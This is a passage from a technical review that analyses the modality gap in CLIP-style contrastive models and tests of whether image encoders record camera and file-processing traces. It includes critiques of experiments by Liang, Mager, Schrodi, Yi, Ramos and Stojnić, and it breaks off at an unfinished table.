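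The two theorems require conflicting conditions. The variance shrinks only while the totals differ from 1, but the proof that the gap persists requires them to equal 1. In simulations with 500 pairs in 64 dimensions, starting from tight clusters 1.8 apart, training moved the totals from the first condition toward the second. No theorem guarantees that the variance along the gap vanishes before the clusters spread out. Starting from tight, separated clusters is realistic, because in 50 random initialisations of CLIP, distances within each modality were much smaller than the distance between modalities. In trained models, the gap is also nearly perpendicular to the variation within each modality, as the theorems predict.

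### Low temperature and ambiguous pairs

The temperature also affects the gap, even in an already trained model. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures, the gap shrank substantially or closed at 0.1 and 1 but not at low temperatures. They also moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, rescaled them to length 1 and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. This doesn't conflict with the cancellation, because real embeddings vary a little in the direction of the gap and the rescaling changes each of them differently.

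Liang and colleagues simulated six image-text pairs on a sphere and again found that the loss rose as the gap between image and text embeddings closed. In two of the pairs, each image lay closer to the other pair's caption than to its own. When they removed this mismatch, closing the gap no longer raised the loss.

In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (July 2026), Mager, Nassar and Hansen removed the difference in modality by giving each of two encoders a different randomly distorted view of the same handwritten digit. The encoders had the same architecture and starting weights but trained separately. At a temperature of 0.01, their outputs ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear probe always identified which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09, the distance was 0.07. At higher temperatures, the probe did no better than chance.

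Mager and colleagues attribute the separation to how the loss penalizes mistakes. At a temperature of 0.01, if a wrong caption scores 0.02 higher than the right one, the loss for that image is about $0.02/0.01 = 2$. Halving all the differences between scores cuts this to about 1 without changing the ranking, and the loss stays near zero for images whose right caption leads by a wide margin. When some mistakes are unavoidable, a low temperature therefore favours embeddings whose similarities lie in a narrow range. They infer that the texts form a tight cluster at a distance from each image.

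The last step is weak because a tight cluster close to the image would also have similarities in a narrow range. In the formula for $\rho$, a shared coordinate compresses the differences between scores just as well when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign as when they have opposite signs. The argument therefore explains why embeddings cluster at low temperatures, but not why images and texts form separate clusters.

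They also call separation a trivial way to satisfy the denominator of the loss, because moving image and text embeddings apart makes all the mismatched pairs less similar. But it also makes the matched pairs less similar, and the loss doesn't change if every score falls by the same amount.

Their remedy, xNCE, is more convincing than this part of the explanation. It mixes the two modalities, so an image's wrong candidates include other images as well as texts. The shared coordinate adds $ab$ to the score of the image's own caption but $a^2$ to the score of another image, which puts the caption at a disadvantage of $a^2-ab$. When a text is matched to images, its own image has a disadvantage of $b^2-ab$ against other texts. The two disadvantages add up to $(a-b)^2$, the squared gap along that axis. With coordinates of 0.4 and −0.4, each disadvantage is 0.32, which is very large at a low temperature.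 The constant no longer cancels, so training strongly favors removing the gap.

On the digits, xNCE cut the distance from 0.75 to 0.09 at a temperature of 0.01. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, the distance was 0.88 with the ordinary loss and 0.12 with xNCE, using only 1% mixing. The xNCE run on COCO started at a temperature of 0.02 instead of 0.01, but the digit experiment used the same temperature for both losses.

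### Captions that say less than images show

Real image-text pairs are ambiguous even when correctly matched, because the image encoder cannot predict which details a caption will mention. Schrodi and colleagues call this information imbalance and argue that it is the main cause of the gap between image and text embeddings.

One experiment tested whether image and text embeddings separate because captions omit information that the images contain. It used images of digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The captions named the digit and a chosen number of these attributes, while the images stayed the same. The more attributes the captions named, the smaller the gap between image and text embeddings after training. When the captions were complete, training closed even a large initial gap. Random initialization alone can't explain these results, because it placed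 the two encoders' embeddings in separate cones in every condition.

The effect also appeared on real data. Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million image-text pairs from the web, using full, half or quarter captions. Full captions gave the smallest gap. Fine-tuning existing models on 7,805 images with very detailed descriptions reduced the centroid distance on COCO from 0.82 to 0.70 for CLIP and from 1.05 to 0.96 for SigLIP. This result is weaker evidence than the CC12M experiment because it lacks a comparison with equally long fine-tuning on short captions.

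Schrodi and colleagues explain the gap between image and text embeddings in terms of the model's confidence. If a caption could describe several images equally well, the model should spread its probability among them. Training can achieve this by raising the temperature, which affects all pairs, or by changing the embeddings. To separate these two effects, they took a model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on quarter captions, once with a learnable temperature and once with the temperature frozen. Confidence fell similarly in both versions, but the frozen one developed a much larger gap. This agrees with the calculation that a shared coordinate lowers the effective scale from 100 to 84, although that calculation doesn't explain why the two modalities should take opposite signs.

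Schrodi and colleagues used a small example to argue that a gap can appear even at the global minimum of the loss. Two images and two captions lie on a circle, and the data contain each correct pair twice and each wrong pair once. Searching in steps of 6°, they found a minimum with the images at 0° and 42° and their captions at 276° and 126° respectively, which puts each image 84° from its own caption.

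The preference for a gap here seems to be an artifact of the search grid. The loss is lowest when each image's own caption gets a probability of 2/3. At a scale of 1, which the paper's figures imply, the right score must then exceed the wrong one by $\log 2 = 0.693$. Placing each image exactly on its caption, with the two pairs 72.1° apart, meets this condition without a gap. But the nearest angle on the grid was 72°, which gives 0.691, and the arrangement the search found, with a gap, is slightly closer at 0.692. The loss in this example has equally good minima with and without a gap.

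Chowers and colleagues object to the whole account with an example in which two images share one caption. The loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide, so there is no gap despite the imbalance. With only one caption, though, a model has nothing to tell apart. The example shows that shared captions do not always cause a gap, but it does not contradict the CC12M result.

### Too few dimensions

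In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) worked out where the contrastive loss is lowest under different limits on the encoders. With no limits, the loss is lowest when each image embedding coincides with its caption's embedding, so the gap is zero. If each modality must stay in a cone of fixed width, the loss for a pair at the centres of the two cones is still lowest when the centres coincide. Yi and colleagues conclude that cones don't cause the gap. Their cones differ from the clusters that Chowers and colleagues describe late in training, because embeddings in a cone still vary in every direction, including along the gap, and so share no coordinate that would cancel out of the loss.

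A gap remains between image and text embeddings when each modality has to stay in its own hyperplane, a flat subspace with one dimension fewer than the full space. The angle between the two centres then shrinks only to the smallest angle possible between the hyperplanes. In CLIP's embeddings of COCO, Yi and colleagues found directions in which a modality doesn't vary at all, and image and text subspaces that overlap only in part. They call this dimensional collapse the true origin of the gap. But the gap in their theorem follows from its assumption that the hyperplanes can't meet at an angle of zero.

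Chowers and colleagues argue that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. In their simulations, a gap persisted when the starting clusters varied equally in all dimensions, and it vanished when the points started on two parallel lines, which is an extreme case of collapse. These simulations concern collapse at the start of training, whereas the hyperplanes restrict the embeddings throughout. Chowers and colleagues' first theorem also suggests a different reading of the evidence from CLIP. If training removes the variance along the gap, each modality loses a dimension, so some collapse in a trained model could result from how the gap developed.

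Yi and colleagues (October 2025) say that the contrastive objective tends to close the gap between image and text embeddings, while Mager and colleagues (July 2026) say that it opens one. Both agree that there would be no gap if the encoders could match every pair perfectly. They disagree about whether the obstacle is embeddings stuck in different subspaces, as Yi and colleagues argue, or pairs that the model can't rank correctly at a low temperature.

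The digit experiment supports the second answer. The gap almost disappeared when the temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.09, with the architecture, starting weights and data unchanged. A fixed limit on what the encoders can represent therefore can't be the cause. Collapse could still contribute if a low temperature makes the embeddings occupy fewer dimensions. Counting the occupied dimensions at each temperature would test that.

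### Which experiments separate the explanations

The most informative experiments change one suspected cause and hold the others still. The distances below are all between centroids.

| Experiment | Distance at start | How well the two inputs match | Temperature | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, ordinary start | 1.19 | photographs and captions | 0.01 | 1.30 |
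| Liang and colleagues, rotated start | 0.04 | photographs and captions | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues, low temperature | about 0 | two distortions of a digit | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues, higher temperature | about 0 | two distortions of a digit | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Schrodi and colleagues, same image twice | 0 | identical | learned | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues, with cropping | 0 | one copy cropped half the time | learned | 0.27 |

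The last two rows show a test of Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe's claim that a contrastive loss with two encoders inherently produces a gap. Schrodi and colleagues gave the same 2,048 photographs to two encoders with the same starting weights. A tiny gap appeared, which slightly supports the claim, but cropping one copy of each photograph made the gap more than four times as large.

Mager and colleagues intended their digit experiment to rule out the data as a cause of the gap, but they rotated, cropped and added noise to each encoder's digit separately. One encoder's input therefore didn't determine the other's, which made the pairs ambiguous, like a photograph and an incomplete caption. The results fit an explanation that requires both ambiguity and a low temperature. Liang and colleagues' simulation also supports this explanation, because removing either the mismatch or the low temperature removed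 the barrier to closing the gap.

Whether the gap closes also depends on where the points start. Schrodi and colleagues optimised 1,000 pairs of random points in 8 dimensions directly, without encoders, and the loss almost completely closed the gap. Chowers and colleagues also optimised points directly, but the gap remained. The main difference is that Schrodi and colleagues' points started spread over the sphere, while Chowers and colleagues' points started in tight, separate clusters.

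A gap can arise in at least two ways. Image and text embeddings can start in separate cones that training never merges, or ambiguous pairs can produce a gap when the temperature is low. CLIP had the conditions for both, with independently initialised encoders, a final temperature of 0.01 and captions from the web. No experiment so far has measured how much each contributed at the scale of CLIP's 400 million pairs. It is also unclear why two encoders that start with the same weights drift apart, when drifting together would reduce the loss equally well.

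### Is modality a shortcut?

Modality is not a shortcut in the strict sense, because it doesn't predict the right answer in the training data. When CLIP matches an image to its caption during training, all the candidates are texts, so being a text can't distinguish the right one. By contrast, each number that Bleeker and colleagues added linked an image to its own captions. When Mager and colleagues reduced the gap from 0.88 to 0.12 with mixed candidates, the share of images whose top result was the right caption stayed at 75.8%.

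Modality is a dominant non-semantic signal rather than a learned cue. A shared coordinate may still lower the training loss by compressing the scores without changing their order, which makes the model less confident about ambiguous pairs.

Ranking by cosine similarity can reasonably be called a shortcut under the broader definition that Geirhos and colleagues use, because it works when all the candidates have the same modality and can fail when they don't. When the query is a photograph and the index is mixed, the shared coordinate adds $a^2$ to the score of every image and $ab$ to the score of every text, so an unrelated photograph can rank above the query's own caption. Training also left this outcome undetermined, as in the example of the stars and moons.

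The stricter usage is useful because it distinguishes problems that need different remedies. In the star and moon pictures, position predicted the right answer, and showing both shapes in all positions would break that link. Modality doesn't predict the right answer, so rebalancing the training pairs in the same way wouldn't help. Mixed candidates work because they change which comparisons the loss makes.

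## Testing embeddings for traces of dataset, camera and file format

Unlike modality, a camera or compression setting may account for very little of the variation among embeddings, so detecting its trace requires labelled images and a classifier. In the oldest test of this kind, a classifier predicts which dataset an image came from.

### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets and trained a linear classifier on simple image descriptors to identify which dataset an image came from. On new images it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some datasets had more city streets and others more countryside, so subject matter could explain much of this. They repeated the test on cars alone, cropped from five datasets, and the classifier still reached 61% against a chance level of 20%. But the cars also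 differed between datasets. One dataset showed them mostly from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

Torralba and Efros distinguish selection bias, a dataset's skew toward certain kinds of picture, from capture bias, which comes from photographers' habits. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) also attributes capture bias to the device used. A classifier that identifies which dataset an image came from could therefore be relying on the subject, the framing or the camera.

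Datasets have since become much larger and more varied, but they are no harder to tell apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images each from YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC and DataComp (both from the wider web). The network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a machine learning background, who could browse the labelled training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4%.

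As a control, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone and trained the network to tell them apart. It could memorise small training sets perfectly, but its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. The 84.7% accuracy therefore reflects real differences between the collections.

That network was trained on images with dataset labels, so its accuracy measures how distinguishable the images are, not what an existing embedding encodes. To test an embedding, Liu and He froze an encoder trained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a linear classifier on top. The classifier reached 76.2% accuracy, which shows that the embeddings encoded which of the three datasets an image came from, even though the encoder had not been trained on any of them.

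### Content or traces?

Liu and He argue that their network found more than file-format traces. When they added noise, blur or colour changes to the training and test images, or reduced their resolution, accuracy stayed between 68.4% and 81.1%. The network's features also carried some information about objects, since a linear classifier trained on them reached 27.7% on ImageNet, compared with 6.7% for features from random weights. Liu and He still describe the concrete form of the bias as largely unclear.

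In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tried to separate the cues. They replaced every image with a version that kept only some of its information, then trained a new classifier on those versions. Chance is again 33.3%, and their accuracy on full images is below 84.7% because they trained for less time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
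| full image | 82.0% |
| fine detail only (high spatial frequencies) | 79.2% |
| image rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| map of the object class at each pixel | 69.8% |
| machine-written one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| average colour of the image | 48.5% |

The caption result is good evidence that the collections differ in content, because captions carry almost no trace of image compression. But the figures don't show how much each cue contributed to the 82.0%. Each one measures how well a classifier does with one cue alone, and the classifier that saw the full images may have relied on something different. Fine detail is also ambiguous, since it includes fur and the outlines of objects as well as JPEG compression marks.

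Zeng and colleagues take the small drop for rebuilt images, from 82.0% to 77.4%, as a sign that low-level traces matter less than content. The autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller code, which should remove such traces. But they don't measure how much it removes, so traces could account for more than the 4.6-point drop.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think that traces account for much more. The collections hold images of different original sizes, and resizing them all to one size leaves interpolation patterns that depend on the original size. These patterns survive the usual corruptions, so Liu and He's tests with noise and blur don't rule them out. Saleknia and Sabokrou report strong dataset classification even on procedurally generated images without meaningful content. They also note that a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%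 in Liu and He's results, far above the human average, which would be strange if the task required understanding the pictures.

Saleknia and Sabokrou instead cluster embeddings from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels or captions, and check whether the clusters match the datasets. Accuracy falls to near chance, and they conclude that classifiers vastly overstate differences in content.

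This conclusion is too strong, because clustering finds the dominant differences, while a classifier can use any difference that the embeddings encode. Suppose two collections each contain half animals and half vehicles, but 70% of the photographs in one are outdoors and only 30% in the other. Two clusters might separate animals from vehicles and so match the collections no better than chance, even though the collections differ in content. A classifier that checks for outdoor scenes would identify the correct collection 70% of the time. Near-chance clustering is therefore compatible with 63.8% accuracy from captions alone.

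The dispute is hard to settle with dataset labels, because datasets differ in subjects, cameras and file processing at the same time. A cleaner test needs a trace unrelated to the picture's subject.

### Giving each image a random file setting

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* and ran it on 47 frozen encoders. Of these, 24 were image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP, 11 were trained with ImageNet's class labels, and 12 were self-supervised (trained on images alone).

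File processing is easy to control because anyone can re-save a picture. Ramos and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, and varied four kinds of processing:

- JPEG compression, with three quality levels and two ways of storing colour, for six settings in all;
- sharpening, at three strengths including none;
- resizing, to half or double the width and height or not at all;
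- interpolation, the formula that computes the new pixels when an image changes size, with four options.

For each kind, they processed every training image with a randomly chosen setting and trained a linear probe to predict the setting from the embedding. They then processed every test image with each setting and averaged the probe's accuracy. A picture of a wolf was as likely to have one setting as another, so recognising the wolf couldn't help the probe.

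The best image-text models predicted the compression, sharpening and resizing of ImageNet images with over 80% accuracy. Chance was about 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, but the best models were still well above the chance level of 25%. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst. The strongest supervised encoders were mostly ConvNeXts, a family of convolutional networks. An image-text model with a ConvNeXt image encoder came first for all four kinds of processing.

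These settings are ordinary. JPEG quality ranged from 75 to 95, and most people would struggle to see a difference within that range. The photographs had also already been compressed and resized, so the probe had to detect the last processing step despite any traces left by earlier ones.

The comparison with chance is secure, but differences in input size make the comparison between encoder families less so. According to the supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, every self-supervised encoder took images 224 pixels wide, while the supervised ConvNeXts took 384 and the image-text models between 224 and 448. Shrinking a photograph averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens the fine patterns that compression leaves. The ConvNeXts and the larger CLIP models could therefore owe some of their advantage to input size. Comparing encoders at the same input size would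 test this.

### Predicting the camera from the edges

Researchers cannot change which camera took an existing photograph, so they need photographs with camera records to test for camera traces. Ramos and colleagues collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 Flickr photographs from 2000 to 2024 with their Exif tags, the metadata a camera writes into the file. They took at most ten photographs a month from any one user. From the tags they made eight labels, including the manufacturer, the model, the exposure and whether the camera was a smartphone.

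These labels correlate with content. Photographers use long lenses for birds, for example, so a probe could predict focal length from the presence of a bird. To address this, Ramos and colleagues blacked out the central 90% of each picture, leaving only a thin frame around the edge, and embedded the result. With this mask, every encoder's accuracy at classifying ImageNet objects fell almost to chance.

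They also put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe could learn that a certain style of garden picture comes from someone who owns a Nikon, recognise the same person's gardens in the test set, and score well without detecting anything about Nikons in general.

With only the frame visible, probes on most image-text models' embeddings distinguished smartphones from other cameras with more than 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. SigLIP was an exception, and most self-supervised encoders also did much worse. When Ramos and colleagues removed the mask, accuracy on the camera labels rose, which suggests that image content helps the probe and that masking it was useful.

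The mask is a good but imperfect control. Even when a model can't tell a thousand kinds of object apart, the visible part of the image can still show blue sky or the yellow light of a kitchen. This would help a probe identify phone pictures if people use phones more often indoors. The date could also help, since smartphone pictures come from the later part of the 24 years and Flickr may have changed how it processes uploads. An above-chance result therefore shows that the embedding contains something correlated with the camera, but not necessarily a mark the camera made.

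The order of masking and cropping also turned out to matter. Ramos and colleagues originally masked each photograph before the encoder cropped it, but in a later version of the paper they crop every picture to the same size before masking it. If the original mask had the same proportions as the photograph, the visible frame was only 2.6% of the width or height at each edge. An encoder that scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 cuts off 6% at each edge, so it would have received a blank image.

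With the corrected mask, which covers 95% of the cropped picture, the gaps between encoder families narrowed, and self-supervised encoders scored highest on some labels. Embeddings from every image-text model, including SigLIP, now predicted the manufacturer correctly more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, and some exceeded 30%. The revision strengthens the claim that encoders in general record something about the camera, but weakens the claim that image-text models differ greatly from other encoders, at least for camera labels.

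### When a trace changes the neighbours

A probe can detect a trace that has no effect on which images lie close together. To measure the effect on neighbours more directly, Ramos and colleagues took each FlickrExif photograph's ten nearest neighbours and counted how many came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). The share was 70.1% for a large CLIP model, 58.6% for SigLIP and 54.0% for DINOv2.

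These photographs were not masked, so subject matter may contribute to the figures, including CLIP's 70.1%. If phone users mostly photograph meals and friends, an encoder that groups images by subject will also group phone pictures together.

The next experiment avoids the problem by using a k-nearest-neighbour classifier to test file settings again, since researchers can change these without changing the subject. For example, the classifier might compare a test photograph of a cat with six stored photographs, three of cats and three of foxes, and let the three most similar vote on the label. Based on content alone, the cats' similarities to the test image are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75, and the foxes' are 0.77, 0.75 and 0.72. In this example, sharing the test image's compression setting adds 0.04 to a stored image's similarity. The numbers are invented, but the five setups are from the paper.

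| Setup | Stored images with the test image's setting | Three nearest | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-same | all six | cat 0.84, cat 0.82, fox 0.81 | cat |
| all-different | none | cat 0.80, cat 0.78, fox 0.77 | cat |
| positives-same | cats only | cat 0.84, cat 0.82, cat 0.79 | cat |
| negatives-same | foxes only | fox 0.81, cat 0.80, fox 0.79 | fox |
| uniform | each at random | varies | nearly always cat |

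All-same is the baseline. In all-different, every stored image loses the same 0.04, so the order doesn't change. The trace matters only when it raises some candidates more than others, as in negatives-same, where it lifts two foxes into the top three. In the uniform setup with six settings, the answer can be wrong only if the two closest foxes both match the test image, which has a probability of 1 in 36.

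The measured results followed this pattern. Accuracy changed substantially in positives-same and negatives-same for some encoders and some kinds of processing, while in all-different and uniform it was usually only slightly below the baseline. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and interpolation mostly had no effect. Image-text models were the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least. In one query that the paper illustrates, four of the ten nearest neighbours showed the right kind of object at baseline, compared with eight in positives-same and two in negatives-same.

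Like the all-different setting, standard robustness tests change the test images but not the training images. An encoder can pass such a test and still be very sensitive to compression.

These experiments show that the trace affects a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, but it may not affect other readouts. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier compares images with other images, which can share a compression setting. When CLIP classifies a photograph, it can instead compare it with class names, which have no compression setting, so the trace can affect the answer only if it brings the photograph closer to some class names than to others.

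The two strongest setups are also artificial, because they require a separately processed collection for every test image, prepared by someone who already knows the right answer. No ordinary test set resembles negatives-same for all its images at once, but a single query can nearly do so. If a museum scanned its own vases and later added thousands of visitors' phone pictures of other objects, a visitor's phone picture of a vase would share its file settings with almost everything except the right answer. The two setups show how far a trace can move the results in bad and good cases, but the uniform setup is a better guide to a collection with mixed settings.

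### The same scene with two cameras

PairCams tests for interference from real cameras. Ramos and colleagues photographed each of 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They kept the angle the same, left the flash off and used automatic exposure and white balance. Nearly all the phones date from 2018 or later, and the other cameras from 2014 or earlier.

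The task is to find the second photograph of the same scene. If the query is a phone picture of a teapot, the right answer is the older camera's picture of that teapot, and the wrong candidates show other scenes. In the "different" condition, the wrong candidates also come from the older type of camera, so no candidate matches the query's camera type. In the "same" condition, the wrong candidates come from phones, so only the right answer differs from the query in camera type. The score is recall@1, the share of queries whose top result is correct.

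Every encoder had lower recall in the "same" condition, and image-text models had the largest drops. A model with nearly perfect recall in the "different" condition could fall below 0.85 in the "same" condition, meaning more than one query in seven returned the wrong scene first. The difference between the two scores measures distraction, or how much a shared camera type leads the search to the wrong picture. It complements metadata prediction, the probe accuracy from the earlier tests.

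This is the best evidence in the paper that camera type affects a realistic search. Every scene exists in both versions, so the wrong candidates can show the same subjects in both conditions, and differences in subject matter can't explain the drop. The drop also occurred without anyone altering the files. The composition of the collection is still artificial, because an ordinary photo library would contain wrong candidates from both types of camera.

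PairCams doesn't isolate an invisible trace, however, because a person might notice some of the differences between its cameras. A recent phone and a compact camera from 2008 differ in colour, contrast and how much of the background is sharp. The experiment also has only 16 camera models, and two of them, the iPhone XR and the Canon IXY 630, took 580 of the 1,460 pictures, so the size of the drop could change with other cameras.

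Ramos and colleagues suspect that image-text models keep these traces because they are trained without the heavy cropping, blurring and colour changes used in self-supervised training. But SigLIP is also trained without these changes and encodes less about compression than many other image-text models, so Ramos and colleagues leave the cause open. Stojnić and colleagues later investigated whether the traces come from correlations between file settings and content in the training data.

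## How training data turn such traces into shortcuts

Stojnić and colleagues argue that training data can lead an encoder to record which camera took a picture, even when it is learning to recognise subjects. People photograph some subjects in typical ways and websites save their pictures with typical settings, so traces of the camera or the software can predict a picture's label or caption. Training favours any cue that lowers the loss, and these traces are easier to learn than the shape of an animal because they are simpler patterns.

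Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of foxes and 100 of badgers, saved at two JPEG qualities.

| | quality 75 | quality 95 |
|---|---|---|
| foxes | 60 | 40 |
| badgers | 40 | 60 |

A model that can't yet tell the animals apart has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$ per photograph. If it uses the compression to give the likelier animal a probability of 0.6, the average loss falls to 0.673. This requires scoring the likelier animal higher by $\log 1.5 = 0.405$. At CLIP's maximum scale of 100, that is a difference of only 0.004 in cosine similarity, slightly less than the 0.005 that changed the prediction from husky to wolf.

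Once the model recognises both animals perfectly by their shape, compression can't improve its answers. So the explanation also requires that the model keeps a cue it learned early, or that some pictures stay ambiguous. Stojnić and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks relied on simple cues even when more informative but more complex ones were available.

### How strongly settings and subjects go together

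Cramér's V measures the association between two sets of categories, from 0 for none to 1 for the strongest possible. For $n$ items,

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(m-1)}}$$

where $m$ is the number of categories in the smaller set. To get $\chi^2$, one takes the difference between each count and the count expected without any association, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. In the example, every expected count is 50 and every difference is 10, so $\chi^2 = 4\times 100/50 = 8$ and $V=\sqrt{8/200}=0.2$.

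Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 between JPEG settings and class labels in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 classes. They then compared published models trained on each dataset, across four architecture families. Embeddings from the ImageNet-21k models consistently encoded more about cameras and file processing, and these traces interfered more with recognising objects.

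V tends to be above zero even when there is no association, because classes differ slightly by chance. With no association and more classes than settings, $V^2$ averages about $(r-1)/(n-1)$ for $r$ classes and $n$ images, which gives a V of about 0.028 in ImageNet-1k and 0.039 in ImageNet-21k. If the published values are uncorrected, removing the chance part leaves about 0.038 and 0.054, so ImageNet-21k still has the stronger association. But it also has eleven times as many images and much finer classes, either of which could make a model more sensitive to small details. The comparison between published models is therefore weak evidence that the correlation is the cause.

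### Tying classes to compression settings

Stojnić and colleagues next varied the correlation directly. They combined 11 JPEG qualities, from 75 to 95, with two ways of storing colour to get 22 settings, and randomly assigned one setting to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data. If the classes are spread evenly over the settings, V equals $p$.

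At $p=0$, a linear probe on the embeddings predicted the JPEG setting only slightly better than chance, and less accurately than a probe on a model trained on the original ImageNet. The probe improved as $p$ increased, and so did probes for resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, even though the experiment had tied only compression to the classes.

When Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the test set by the same rule as the training set, object recognition accuracy rose with $p$. On the original test set, weak correlations did no noticeable harm, but stronger ones increasingly reduced accuracy. The models had therefore learned to use the compression setting as a shortcut. Even at $p=100\%$, about 45 classes shared each setting, so the models still needed the picture's content to tell those classes apart.

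Stojnić and colleagues also measured distraction, here the difference in k-nearest-neighbour accuracy between the positives-same and negatives-same setups, and found that it too increased with $p$. Two vision transformers showed the same trends, as did a ResNet-50 trained on data that tied classes to 13 degrees of resizing rather than to compression.

In another version of the experiment, a fraction of the classes always had their own setting, and the remaining classes had random ones. Stojnić and colleagues report that this affected the models more than giving the same fraction of images in every class a matching setting. However, this design also produces a stronger correlation. If a fraction $q$ of classes is perfectly tied to settings, V is $\sqrt{q}$, so 20% gives a V of 0.45 instead of 0.2. This could explain some or all of the difference.

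By the same formulas, ImageNet-1k's V of 0.047 could mean that about 5% of the images in every class share a setting typical of that class, or that two classes in a thousand always have their own setting and the rest have no typical setting. Because V is an average, it doesn't distinguish a slight bias in every class from a strong shortcut in a few.

#### Correlation or lack of variety?

Setting $p$ to 0 removes the correlation, but it also gives every class a mixture of all 22 settings. A model trained on images of foxes at every compression level may learn to ignore compression because of that variety.

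An experiment with generated images makes this alternative more plausible. Stojnić and colleagues trained models on pictures of ImageNet's classes that they generated with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. A probe on the resulting embeddings predicted compression with 29.9% accuracy, against about 17% by chance, and resizing with 61.6%, against 33%, although the researchers had expected the generated pictures to carry no traces of cameras or processing. Models trained on the original ImageNet gave comparable results.

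One possible explanation is that the generator imitates the traces in its training photographs, including how they correlate with the subjects. But a model trained on images with only one compression setting also can't learn that compression doesn't matter. One could test for this imitation by running a JPEG classifier on the generated pictures and checking whether its predictions differ between classes.

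#### Following the trace through the network

Stojnić and colleagues also trained probes to predict compression from the output of each of the ResNet-50's five blocks. The probes were already accurate after the second block and more accurate after the third. In the deeper blocks, accuracy fell for the model trained on the original ImageNet but kept rising for the model trained with a strong correlation between compression and class.

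Early layers therefore pick up the trace in both models, and the training data affect whether later layers discard it. In the model trained with the compression correlation, information about resizing also persisted into the deeper blocks. This fits the idea that the model keeps a broad range of fine pixel patterns rather than learning to recognise only JPEG compression. The experiment used networks trained on class labels, so it doesn't show that CLIP's layers behave the same way.

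### Cameras and captions

When a model is trained on captions instead of class labels, a trace must predict the caption to become a shortcut. For example, if photos with football captions tend to be taken with long lenses, traces of a long lens make a football caption more likely.

About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a revised release of LAION-2B, still have Exif tags. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of these images into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings varied between topics. For example, football pictures were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. They drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each. V here measures the association between topics and combinations of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light).

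| Subset | How they chose the images | V |
|---|---|---|
| stronger | only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera settings | 0.396 |
| baseline | at random | 0.255 |
| weaker | equal numbers from each topic within a combination | 0.166 |

They trained a ResNet-50 image encoder with CLIP's loss on each subset. The stronger correlation consistently increased distraction, and the weaker one tended to reduce it. The encoder recognized ImageNet objects best after training on the subset with the weaker correlation and worst after training on the subset with the stronger one. Two other image encoders gave consistent results.

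The linear probes were less conclusive, and Stojnić and colleagues treat distraction as the more important measure. This is reasonable for judging whether a trace affects the answers, because an encoder could record the camera equally well in all three cases while the correlation changes how much the camera affects comparisons between pictures. But they also proposed that correlations make models encode more metadata, and the evidence for this is weak for cameras and captions.

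Limiting each combination of settings to 40 topics also complicates the comparison, because it reduces the variety of subjects seen with each camera, and that could by itself make object recognition worse. The topics' overall shares were broadly similar across the subsets, so this concern is smaller but remains.

The training runs were also small, with 320 pairs per batch compared with CLIP's 32,768. A larger batch contains more captions that fit the picture's content almost as well as the right one, so a weak trace may more often help the model pick out the right one. The experiment therefore shows that caption training can turn camera correlations into a distraction, but it does not measure how large the effect was in OpenAI's CLIP.

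SigLIP's weaker traces of compression are harder to explain this way. Its training data may have had weaker correlations, but outsiders can't check this because the data are private.

### Reducing the sensitivity

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies. One randomly applies colour jitter (small shifts in colour), greyscale conversion and blur to the training images. The other adds a linear layer to a trained model.

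The layer was trained on ImageNet pictures re-saved with known JPEG settings, alternating between two steps. In one step, a linear classifier learned to predict the setting from the layer's output. In the other, the layer learned to make the classifier's predictions as uniform as possible and to push apart pictures with the same setting, while keeping its output close to the original embeddings. The results below are for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet.

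| Remedy | JPEG probe (%) | Manufacturer probe (%) | Object accuracy (%) | JPEG distraction (points) | Camera distraction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
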